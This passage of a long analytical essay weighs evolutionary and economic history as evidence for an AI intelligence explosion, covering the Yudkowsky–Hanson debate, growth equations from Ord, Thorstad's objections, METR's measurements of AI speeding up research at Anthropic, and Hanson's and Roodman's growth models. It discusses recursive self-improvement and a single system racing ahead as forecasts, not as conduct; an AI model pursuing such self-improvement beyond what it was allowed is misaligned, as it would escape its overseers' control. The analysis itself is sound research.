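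In the comfortable conditions, sex made no difference, and none of the populations became measurably fitter. In the stressful conditions, the sexual populations ended up about 67 percent fitter than their ancestor on average, compared with 6 percent for the asexual ones. The figures are rough, because there were only three populations of each type, one of them died out, and fitness rose and fell erratically. Still, the sexual populations were consistently fitter from generation 225 onward.

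Yudkowsky's three quantities help explain the results. In comfortable conditions there were few useful mutations to find, so the slope was close to zero and a more efficient search brought almost no benefit. An important meta-level change can therefore have no visible effect until the environment changes, perhaps much later. This is a decent reason not to expect the fossil record to show a sudden acceleration at the origin of sex.

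Gray and Goddard also raised the mutation rate about tenfold in some of the populations. In the stressful conditions, this made no significant difference to the sexual populations, while the asexual ones appeared to do worse. Their explanation is that in an asexual population a useful mutation remains stuck with any harmful ones in the same genome, while sex can separate them. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so having more of them does not help unless selection can separate the useful ones from the rest. In this experiment, whether the population searched with or without sex mattered more than how many mutations it tried.

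Most other experiments also found that sex speeds up adaptation. *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci* (2017) found the effect at the beginning of adaptation in small animals that lived in salty water with little food. *Embracing Complexity* (2023), a review of yeast experiments, reports that populations adapt quickly when they start with plenty of genetic variation, and that sex makes this adaptation more efficient. The populations adapt mostly through variants already present rather than new mutations.

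But sex can break up combinations of genes that selection had been maintaining, as Parée and Teotonio note in *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination*. It also has other serious drawbacks. A parent passes on only half its genes to each offspring, and producing sex cells can take much longer than dividing. *The Origin and the Adaptive Function of Genetic Recombination in Sexual Reproduction* (2026) recounts many unsuccessful attempts to show mathematically that the benefit of the variation sex produces outweighs these drawbacks. Faster adaptation therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim about what sex does, but it may not fully explain why sex is so common.

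### Rare changes and distant benefits

Yudkowsky's second reply rejected the label "meta-level determinism" and argued that most of history should reflect object-level innovations, because meta-level ones are so rare. For example, animals depend on cells that share the same genes but specialize in different jobs. This specialization made an enormous range of new bodies possible without changing how selection works. Brains then became more sophisticated for hundreds of millions of years while selection worked in much the same way. He saw no reason an object-level innovation could not be huge. Growth could even be exponential without any meta-level change, if each new gene or piece of knowledge made further improvements easier to find.

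Hanson replied that they could agree on this. He said the "oomph" of an innovation depends on much more than whether it is meta, although meta-level innovations may well be bigger on average. This seems right, but it makes the theory much weaker. If object-level innovations can be just as large and can produce acceleration by themselves, a large past acceleration is not evidence that something reached the meta level.

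A fixed optimizer does not always produce improvements at an accelerating rate. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* (Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) followed 205 populations in three environments and found that the yeast kept accumulating mutations at a steady rate, but its fitness rose more and more slowly. Yudkowsky had described the opposite pattern in history, with constant optimization producing better designs at an accelerating rate. A flask is a poor model of the natural world because it contains no predators or parasites and its conditions hardly change, so the yeast soon uses up the easy improvements. But that suggests that the acceleration Yudkowsky described came from new opportunities, and that constant optimization can't be relied on to produce it.

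Yudkowsky's third reply explains why meta-level changes might be rare even if valuable. By his rough estimate, a mutation has to help its carriers within about two generations or it will disappear, so evolution cannot favor one for benefits that are a thousand generations away. A biologist could easily think of ways to improve evolution, but most would be too complicated to arise by chance or would take too long to help the animals that had them. Their rarity in nature is therefore poor evidence that engineers would find them difficult.

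This is the best of the three replies, although the rule about distant benefits has exceptions. *Variation in phenotype, genotype, and somatic diversity among asexual Schmidtea mediterranea planarians* (2025), a study of flatworms, notes that giving up sex has short-term benefits but seems to be a long-term disadvantage, which may be why very old asexual species are scarce. If so, a distant benefit can help preserve sex, because species that lose sex tend to die out, even though that benefit could not have caused sex to evolve. However, some ancient asexual lineages remove harmful mutations at least as well as their sexual relatives do, according to *Stepwise emergence of recombination suppression precedes fissiparous asexuality* (2026).

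The same trait can also have both immediate and distant benefits. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that parasites evolve quickly, so parents with genetically varied offspring may gain an advantage in the next generation. People can plan ahead, but they don't always pursue distant benefits much better than evolution does. Yudkowsky thought that civilizations invest too little in improving how they think and discover things, because the results are slow and uncertain and everyone shares the benefits.

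### Why expect the next change to be different?

Hanson ended the exchange about farming by asking why, if changes to the meta level did not cause past accelerations, anyone should worry that a future change of this kind will cause one.

Yudkowsky's answer, from his later essays, is that the earlier changes were isolated. Sex made selection more efficient, but it did not help selection produce further improvements of that kind. An AI that improved its own research methods could use the better methods to look for further improvements. In *Life's Story Continues*, he argued that if life and technology had come this far without such feedback, the results with it should be far more dramatic.

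A single improvement does differ from a repeating one, and what happens when improvements feed back is partly a mathematical question. But Yudkowsky can't use the epochs of life as evidence of what happens when something reaches the meta level, and then dismiss sex and writing as too unlike a self-improving AI when the dates don't fit and their effects on growth turn out to be weak.

Hanson also pointed out that a system able to change itself may still not know what to change. Yudkowsky accepted this for weak systems, and compared a weak AI that could edit its own code to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Gray and Goddard's yeast is a small-scale example of the same problem, because a higher mutation rate changed how the search worked but did not help the yeast. So removing a protected level should not be enough to cause an acceleration, and a forecaster also needs to know when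 an AI becomes good enough at AI research to make useful changes.

Hanson argued in 2008 that changes to the process of innovation had far more impact than any other innovations. He made the case again in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), which credited all the great accelerations, from the origin of natural selection to industry, to "meta-innovation", meaning improvements in how we try new things and spread the better versions. He expected another within roughly 150 years. But he thought the common element in these improvements was better ways to spread innovations, not better ways to create them. Reproduction spread useful genes, and culture let people copy what worked for others. Farming may have linked scattered groups through long-distance travel, trade and conquest, and industry may have depended on networks of European experts who shared techniques through mathematics and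 Latin. Sex, language, writing and computers, by contrast, did not seem to change the growth rate when they arrived, although they may have been necessary for later changes.

Hanson was fairly confident about the older causes and much less confident about farming and industry. His general claim is close to true by definition, because anything that makes innovation faster counts as a meta-innovation, but his emphasis on spreading could be wrong. A reader objected that natural selection creates new designs through errors in copying, so it makes little sense to credit the copying alone, and the same is true of people who alter a technique as they learn it. If Hanson is right, though, the history of growth gives more reason to watch for AI systems that share what they learn quickly than for one that improves itself in isolation.

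Neither account gives a strong historical reason to expect removing the protected level to cause a sudden acceleration. Yudkowsky said he needed less from history than Hanson because he was not trying to predict a doubling time. He only wanted to answer easy questions, such as whether the speed of optimization would fall "into the narrow range that would permit a smooth soft takeoff" (a gradual rise in AI ability). One reader replied that calling the range narrow implied he had worked out how likely the various curves were, and that presenting that analysis "would be an excellent place to start".

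## What follows when an optimizer can improve itself

If an optimizer's products take over the optimizing, its growth depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. The growth curve is easy to calculate for any assumed amount of help. But history is a poor guide to what that amount will be, because the products of earlier optimizers mostly did not improve the optimizers themselves.

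### Folding the curve

Chip engineers work for years to produce faster chips. Those chips run better design software, but the engineers still think with the same brains, which Yudkowsky counts as a protected level. If they could produce better engineers instead, each round's output would become the next round's input. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described this as folding the curve of optimization in against product out. He expected a folded curve either to level off or to rise sharply, because only a narrow range of returns would lead to anything in between.

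A simple equation describes a folded curve:

dx/dt = k xᵖ

Here x is the system's ability, dx/dt is how fast it grows, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent p is the strength of the feedback. Each time ability doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2ᵖ. If p is 0, ability has no effect on the rate, as with an optimizer whose protected level never changes. If p is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast.

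The table shows the ability of four systems that start at x = 1 with k = 0.1 a year.

| p | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 400 | no finite value |

The last row follows the formula x = 1 ÷ (1 − t/20)², whose denominator is zero at year 20. A real system would run into some limit before then, so the formula implies only that growth becomes extremely fast as year 20 approaches. At year 5 the four systems are still so similar that slight measurement noise would hide the differences between them.

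Yudkowsky's all-or-nothing prediction does not follow from this equation alone. Any value of p from 0 to 1 leaves the system between 3 and 7.4 after 20 years, and nothing in the mathematics makes those values of p unlikely. The pace also depends on k. If k were 10 a year, a system with p = 0.5 would reach 36 within a year, even though its growth is slower than exponential.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), describes a model, adapted from the economist Charles Jones, in which x is how efficiently AI uses its computers. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same machines. But twice as many researchers usually achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Each discovery also leaves harder ones for later. The exponent p is 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers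 add and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is therefore faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6, for example, p is 1.2 if β is 0.4, but only 0.8 if β is 0.8.

The history of life does not supply these numbers, because it contains no loop of this kind. Human population growth is a closer case, since more people have more ideas, and some of those ideas make it possible to feed more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the population's growth rate over the past million years had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. But the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), recalls a 1960 model of this type that predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual figure is a little over 8 billion, because people in most countries started having fewer children.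 Growth stopped accelerating within a few decades, even though the loop was very old. The loop had also increased only the number of brains, without improving them.

The value of p also depends on the units. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players, which suggests p = 0. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially if you measure their odds of beating a fixed opponent, which suggests p = 1. There is no agreed natural unit for intelligence, so it is unclear what it would mean to learn the value of p from history. Whether a curve becomes vertical is less sensitive to the choice of units, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm.

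### What human evolution says about returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He described three possibilities:

- *Fizzle.* The return grows only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work yield 10 units of improvement, adding those 10 to the next round yields barely more than 10 again.
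- *Combustion.* The return resembles that of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI gradually does more of the work and growth gradually speeds up.
- *Explosion.* Each improvement quickly pays for a larger one, so a single system could race ahead of everyone else.

His historical case for an explosion starts with human ancestors. He argued that if intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken perhaps ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. *Australopithecus* appeared a little over 4 million years ago, *Homo erectus* about 1.9 million and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so the later step was shorter, at roughly 1.6 million years compared with 2.3 million.

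This is decent evidence against a very steep rise in difficulty over that stretch, but only if selection was about equally strong throughout. Once our ancestors had tools and something like language, a better brain may have been more useful, and selection on brains may have grown stronger. The later step would then have received more optimization per million years. We also have no common unit for measuring the two steps, so nobody can say whether they were equally large. Yudkowsky called this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a fuller analysis led to roughly the same conclusion. He also gave a separate section to the selection effect, which could distort this evidence too.

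Even if we accept all the evidence, it does not show that self-improvement would lead to an explosion. Suppose constant effort by natural selection produced steady gains in ability, so that dx/dt was constant. If effort instead grows in proportion to ability, the equation becomes dx/dt = kx, which means p = 1 and growth is exponential. For growth to be faster than that, useful research must increase more than proportionally with the system's ability. Human evolution can't tell us whether it would, because none of our ancestors worked on the design of their own brains.

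Yudkowsky expected an AI's growth to be sharply above the human curve because the AI could reinvest its gains in its own mind. Other things being equal, one can reasonably expect a loop with this extra connection to run faster than one without it. How much faster would depend on the value of p, which is missing.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad thinks that nobody has adequately supported the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. He disputes a strong hypothesis, on which AI's intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubles every two years. He argues that the people who predict faster growth have the burden of proof, though he does not say that such growth is impossible. He also gives four further reasons to expect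 a slowdown.

Ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks limit progress too. If a tenth of the time a process takes can't be reduced, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Chips also face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Ability seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

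Thorstad also replies to David Chalmers, who had proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer despite having what Chalmers considered a relatively small advantage in ability over an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A theory of sustained growth needs the relationship to hold through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

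These are good reasons to think that β is greater than zero, but growth still accelerates as long as β is smaller than λ. Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how large the gap between them could be. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at a constant rate increased 18-fold. The number of transistors on a chip doubled 21 or 22 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, research effort would have grown much faster than the amount needed. Twice as many transistors do not amount to twice as many researchers, and the industry also needed increasingly expensive factories, but the example still shows that falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion.

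The argument that ability lags behind resources has a similar weakness. Part of Thorstad's evidence is that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad could fairly answer that anyone who prefers another scale should explain why that scale measures intelligence.

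His main point still holds, because nobody has shown that λ stays above β while ability grows by many orders of magnitude. But a forecast can fall well short of the claim he argues against and still be dramatic. The process in his bottleneck example could run ten times faster, and Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up of AI research would pack a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

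### How long one round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a system got slightly better every instant and used each gain immediately. In practice, a company trains a model, uses it in research and later trains a successor. Suppose the system with p = 1.5 could use its gains only once a year. It would reach about 53 by year 20, instead of growing without limit, and about 5,900 by year 25. Growth would still be enormous, but the total would remain finite in every year.

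Ord proves in general that the growth curve cannot reach a vertical asymptote if the time for one round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, never falls below some minimum. Only a finite number of rounds then fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, however large. To reach an asymptote, the rounds must shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all finish within four years. If the rounds take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, they don't shrink fast enough, because the total time grows without limit. The gain from each round matters little and can even get smaller every time, as long as the gains add up without limit.

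Yudkowsky had used a nuclear example in which timing is just as important. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of short-lived reaction products. If the reactor had reached 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster, with the same return per neutron. Fermi could plan for this because he understood neutrons well, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands intelligence that well.

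Ord doubts that the rounds of AI improvement can shrink to almost nothing. Changing the software around a model may take seconds, but better training takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quickest changes affect only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while rounds got shorter, settle at a fast exponential rate once rounds could shrink no further, and eventually level off.

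He also shows that a growth record isn't enough to determine whether an explosion will happen without strong assumptions about the equation. Suppose some measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. That is faster than exponential, and under the simple equation it would point to a vertical asymptote. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the curve would never become vertical. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's single observation therefore applies to longer records too, including records of slow growth, which don't rule out a later explosion.

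### Measurements from inside an AI company

Direct evidence about AI's effect on AI research has been available since 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff into Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warned that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's public case rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

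METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. It guessed that AI's contribution accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Doubling the speed of progress may take far more than twice as much research. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software, so doubling it through software alone requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally for those tests, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the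 easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times as much labor.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve. Such reports deserve some suspicion, because in a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had actually made them 19 percent slower. AI has become far better since then, but people may still misjudge how much it helps. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, made a lower estimate. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day, and he inferred from this that each researcher was getting more than twice as much done. One reader objected that faster coding lets people test more ideas without making good ideas any more common.

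If Cotra is roughly right, ten times the research labor only doubles the rate of progress. Self-improvement could still accelerate if each new model increased research labor by enough. She thinks this could compound very rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is a useful warning, but it extends about a year of data into the range where, according to Ord's analysis, a short record is least useful for telling possible futures apart.

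Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR ruled out the computing power used for training, but companies also use a great deal for experiments, and a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy more. His formula makes software progress proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Ten times the labor on the same computers would then speed up progress about 3.5 times, while ten times both would speed it up ten times. When he counts the extra computing power separately, AI's share falls below half. The two accounts differ partly in whether they credit AI with the effect of that extra computing power. AI may be the reason the company wants the extra machines, but it does not yet make them by itself.

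Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In early November 2026, Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had. It based this on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's statement is informative because the company can see evidence that the public can't. But it is a forecast, so it should not count as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

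### People, chips and experiments

Research requires programming, but also judgment about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this judgment separately from programming skill. A model or a human expert designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent carried them all out. Each attempt could use one high-end graphics processor for 40 hours. A model's score was the computing time used by the best human attempt divided by the time the model needed to match it, so a model that matched a 40-hour result in 20 hours scored 2.

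The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The scores of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

A second measure from the same experiments showed no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the quality of the final results, ignoring computing time, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The models' speed at reaching good results improved much faster than the quality of their final results, so a forecaster's estimate of p would depend heavily on which measure they chose. In what they called a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, and the estimated chance that improving research judgment alone could sustain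 an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent.

The models mostly adjusted or combined known methods. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human ones. The lack of invention therefore reflects the limits of 40 hours on one processor more than a weakness specific to AI. The models had more trouble than the experts telling real improvements from random variation. In four of the tasks, two models worked without seeing how they would be scored, which is closer to ordinary research. Their efficiency fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to be sure.

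All of this falls short of a closed loop. In TasteVal, people chose the problems and defined success, and every idea still had to be tested by experiment. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the assessment at Anthropic, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR measured a loop in which AI speeds up people, who decide what to build and run it on machines that other companies make. That is already more of a loop than natural selection or human thought had, because the product now does a good share of the work of improving the next one.

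People may not stay in the loop for long. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happens, each round will still include experiments and months of training on a limited supply of chips, so the loop's speed will depend on how much AI can shorten these steps.

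## Forecasts from past jumps in growth rates

Hanson based his best-known forecast only on how fast the world economy has grown. He found that growth had sped up suddenly a few times and asked what another such jump would look like. His forecast therefore doesn't need the exponent that determines how fast a self-improving system grows, which the history of life does not provide.

### Two million years in three curves

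*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) models world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Nobody recorded this before modern times, so Hanson used a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who had inferred output from population estimates. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people produced roughly twice as much. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points.

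He wanted to describe them as a sequence of growth modes, periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. He first added exponential curves together. Every mode is present in the sum from the start, but farming's curve begins far below hunting's and doubles much faster, so it eventually overtakes hunting and determines how fast the total grows. Four curves fit the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best single curve of continuously accelerating growth had an error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

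One of the four curves doubled every 58 years and matched no obvious era. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried a more flexible way to combine two curves, x and y:

combined output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch to the faster curve more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Three curves were now enough, with an average error of 1.7 percent. The fitted a was 2.4 for the sudden switch to farming and 0.094 for the gradual switch to industry. Hanson's explanation was that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming, for example, freed workers for factories.

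| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth during the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 doublings | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 doublings (480-fold) | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 doublings (190-fold) | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 9.2 doublings (590-fold) by 2000 | about 140-fold |

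The first row tracks the growth of the largest animal brains, which Hanson included because he thought an economy had to wait for a land animal with hands and a brain of human size. The last row doesn't match the economy of 2000, when the paper was written and the economy was doubling about every 15 years, because in his model the change to industry was so gradual that it was still only about half complete.

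### Extrapolating to the next mode

The forecast assumes that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones:

1. Start with industry's doubling time of 6.3 years.
2. Divide it by the size of a past jump. The three jumps in the table give doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.
3. For the date, assume that industry will bring as much growth as an earlier mode did. It had already brought more than hunting or farming, so on those precedents the jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the jump comes in 2072.

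Hanson concluded that the world economy would probably enter a new mode within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote "days, not years". This is much the same forecast, since his three results range from 9 to 16 days. If growth first became noticeably faster in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the following six years than in the previous two million.

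The three results agree so closely mainly because of the flexible formula. In the plain sum, the odd 58-year curve also counts as a mode, which adds a 15-fold jump and a 4-fold jump to the record. The next doubling time could then be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. The two models fit almost equally well, so the data give little basis for choosing between a forecast that the economy will double every two weeks and one that it will double every four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson's early announcement of the idea in June 1998, had given the wider range, from one month to four years.

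In 2008 he repeated the forecast in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He now used a doubling time of 15 years for industry and past speed-ups of 60-fold and 250-fold, and he expected the economy to double every week to every month after the next jump. That range doesn't quite match his figures, since 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Starting from the earlier model's 6.3 years gives roughly a week to a month.

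Both versions counted animal brains as an earlier growth mode, and he now suggested that the growth of the universe might be another. The economy had doubled ten times under industry, compared with nine times under hunting and seven under farming, so a jump already seemed overdue. If industry lasted for 16 doublings, as the growth of brain size had, the jump would come around 2075. But six more doublings at 15 years each would take until almost 2100, so the 2075 date probably comes from the earlier model too.

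Hanson tested his method by fitting both models to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much the economy would grow by 2000. The plain sum gave a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold, while the flexible formula gave 22-fold. The flexible formula got industry's eventual doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the changeover in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method was worse at predicting timing than growth rates.

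Growth since 2000 has been slower than the flexible model predicts. In that model, growth at the changeover is halfway between farming's rate and industry's, which comes to about 5.5 percent in 2020, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years. The world economy actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. DeLong's series includes about 0.7 percent of extra growth a year to allow for better products, but this accounts for less than half of the gap. Every forecast of a two-week doubling starts from a 6.3-year doubling time, which the economy has not been approaching.

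The forecast does not include a cause for the jump. In 2008, Hanson suggested machines that could do most human mental work, which he expected to be copies of human brains. He reasoned that because about two thirds of income in rich countries pays for labor, no improvement to a single industry could have a comparable effect. If factories could make workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, the workforce could grow much faster too. These machines would not have to be more intelligent than people, so a forecast of faster economic growth is different from a forecast of a much better optimizer, although both are often called the singularity.

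### One accelerating process

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tested the opposite idea, that growth has sped up as the economy has become larger, without separate modes. He presented the work in a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), and explained it in plainer language in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The technical paper appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, but it is the same 2020 paper, with data ending in 2019.

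Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with four million people living on $400 a year each, for a world product of $1.6 billion. It ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019, in the same 1990 dollars. He did not rely on older figures in his preferred version, partly because they are so uncertain and partly because he thought language had changed how ideas spread. The core of the model is simple:

growth rate = s × yᴮ + δ + random shocks

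Here y is world product, s sets the pace, and δ is a slow, steady loss. The shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. A larger economy grows faster if B is above zero, while at zero its size has no effect on its growth rate. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy makes it grow about one and a half times as fast. In the equation for a self-improving system, this corresponds to p = 1.55, which is well within the range where growth becomes infinite in a finite time.

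Roodman hoped that random shocks would make infinite growth merely possible, but it remained almost certain in his model. He ran 10,000 simulated histories forward from 2019, and the modeled chance that growth never becomes infinite was about one in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite growth was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Different choices about which data to include moved the median only between 2041 and 2060.

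He did not believe the economy would become infinite. He took the result as a sign that an economy whose growth depends on its own size is unstable, and could collapse as well as explode. When he changed a related model so that production used up natural resources, output soared and then crashed to zero.

If the model starts in 1 million BC instead, the chance that humanity would ever take off is only about 2 percent. Roodman noted that the selection effect could explain this, since nobody would be writing papers about growth in the other 98 percent of histories. He thinks it more likely that the model leaves out something important about early humans, and this is surely at least part of the answer.

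Roodman also checked whether the model could have predicted each stage of history from what came before. If the model were right, actual output should fall at random points in the range of simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Every observation since 1990 has been low. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with the past, as Hanson's modes would suggest, rather than chance variation in one smooth process.

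In the model, the recent slowdown can only be a run of bad luck. Roodman also used only one observation per decade after 1950, because he thought annual figures might mix short-term ups and downs with the long-term trend. With annual figures, B falls from 0.55 to 0.43. His reason is sensible, but the choice gives the slowdown less influence on the forecast.

He thought the slowdown was the real puzzle. Standard theories easily explain why growth should accelerate, since more people and more output lead to more ideas, which everyone can use, but no equally simple theory explains why output per person in the richest economies has grown so steadily for two centuries. His point about theory is fair, but people can observe steady growth without explaining it.

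### How much of the record is guesswork

DeLong rightly described his own figures for the very long run as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in *WEEK 2*, from a graduate course he taught in early 2026. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who spent months checking the sources, concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that most pre-modern data are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, the population figures that Michael Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

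Hanson's oldest figures also have problems. Roodman noticed that the figure of half a million people in 750,000 BC doesn't match its source's assumptions of 34.5 million square kilometers of inhabited land and 0.28 people per square kilometer, which give 9.65 million people. The source's author readily accepted that there was probably an error. If the larger figure were correct, the human population would have shrunk by more than half between then and the beginning of farming. The figure of 10,000 people two million years ago is a genetic estimate of how many ancestors contributed to today's population, and many more people may have been alive.

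Errors like these affect Hanson's forecast less than one might expect, because his method depends on the number of times the population doubled. If 100,000 people had been alive two million years ago instead of 10,000, the population would have doubled only about every 375,000 years, and the jump to farming would have been about 410-fold. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of under six days instead of nine, a difference too small to matter for planning.

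They matter much more for the question of whether growth accelerated smoothly. Garfinkel was testing Kremer's claim that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. He found almost no evidence that the industrial revolution continued an old trend, and thought it could just as well have been a single transition. The best archaeological data were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. He thought it most likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with only a rough upper limit on its rate.

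Paul Christiano agreed in a reply that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. Growth in that period looks faster than in the ten thousand years before it, but a 50 percent error in the population estimate for the year 1 could change that. He argued, though, that discarding these figures removes evidence on both sides. The best data, from 1500 onward, show growth accelerating over several centuries, which three separate exponentials fit badly. The exponentials also need more adjustable parameters than Roodman's model, so they ought to fit better.

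Roodman objected in reply that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is exactly 1, as Kremer had found. Growth still becomes infinite if B is 0.55. Roodman was still open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and he pointed out that Hanson's modes lead to much the same result. If the economy were doubling every two weeks and another jump of the same size followed, it would then double every few hours, and the next jump would come very soon.

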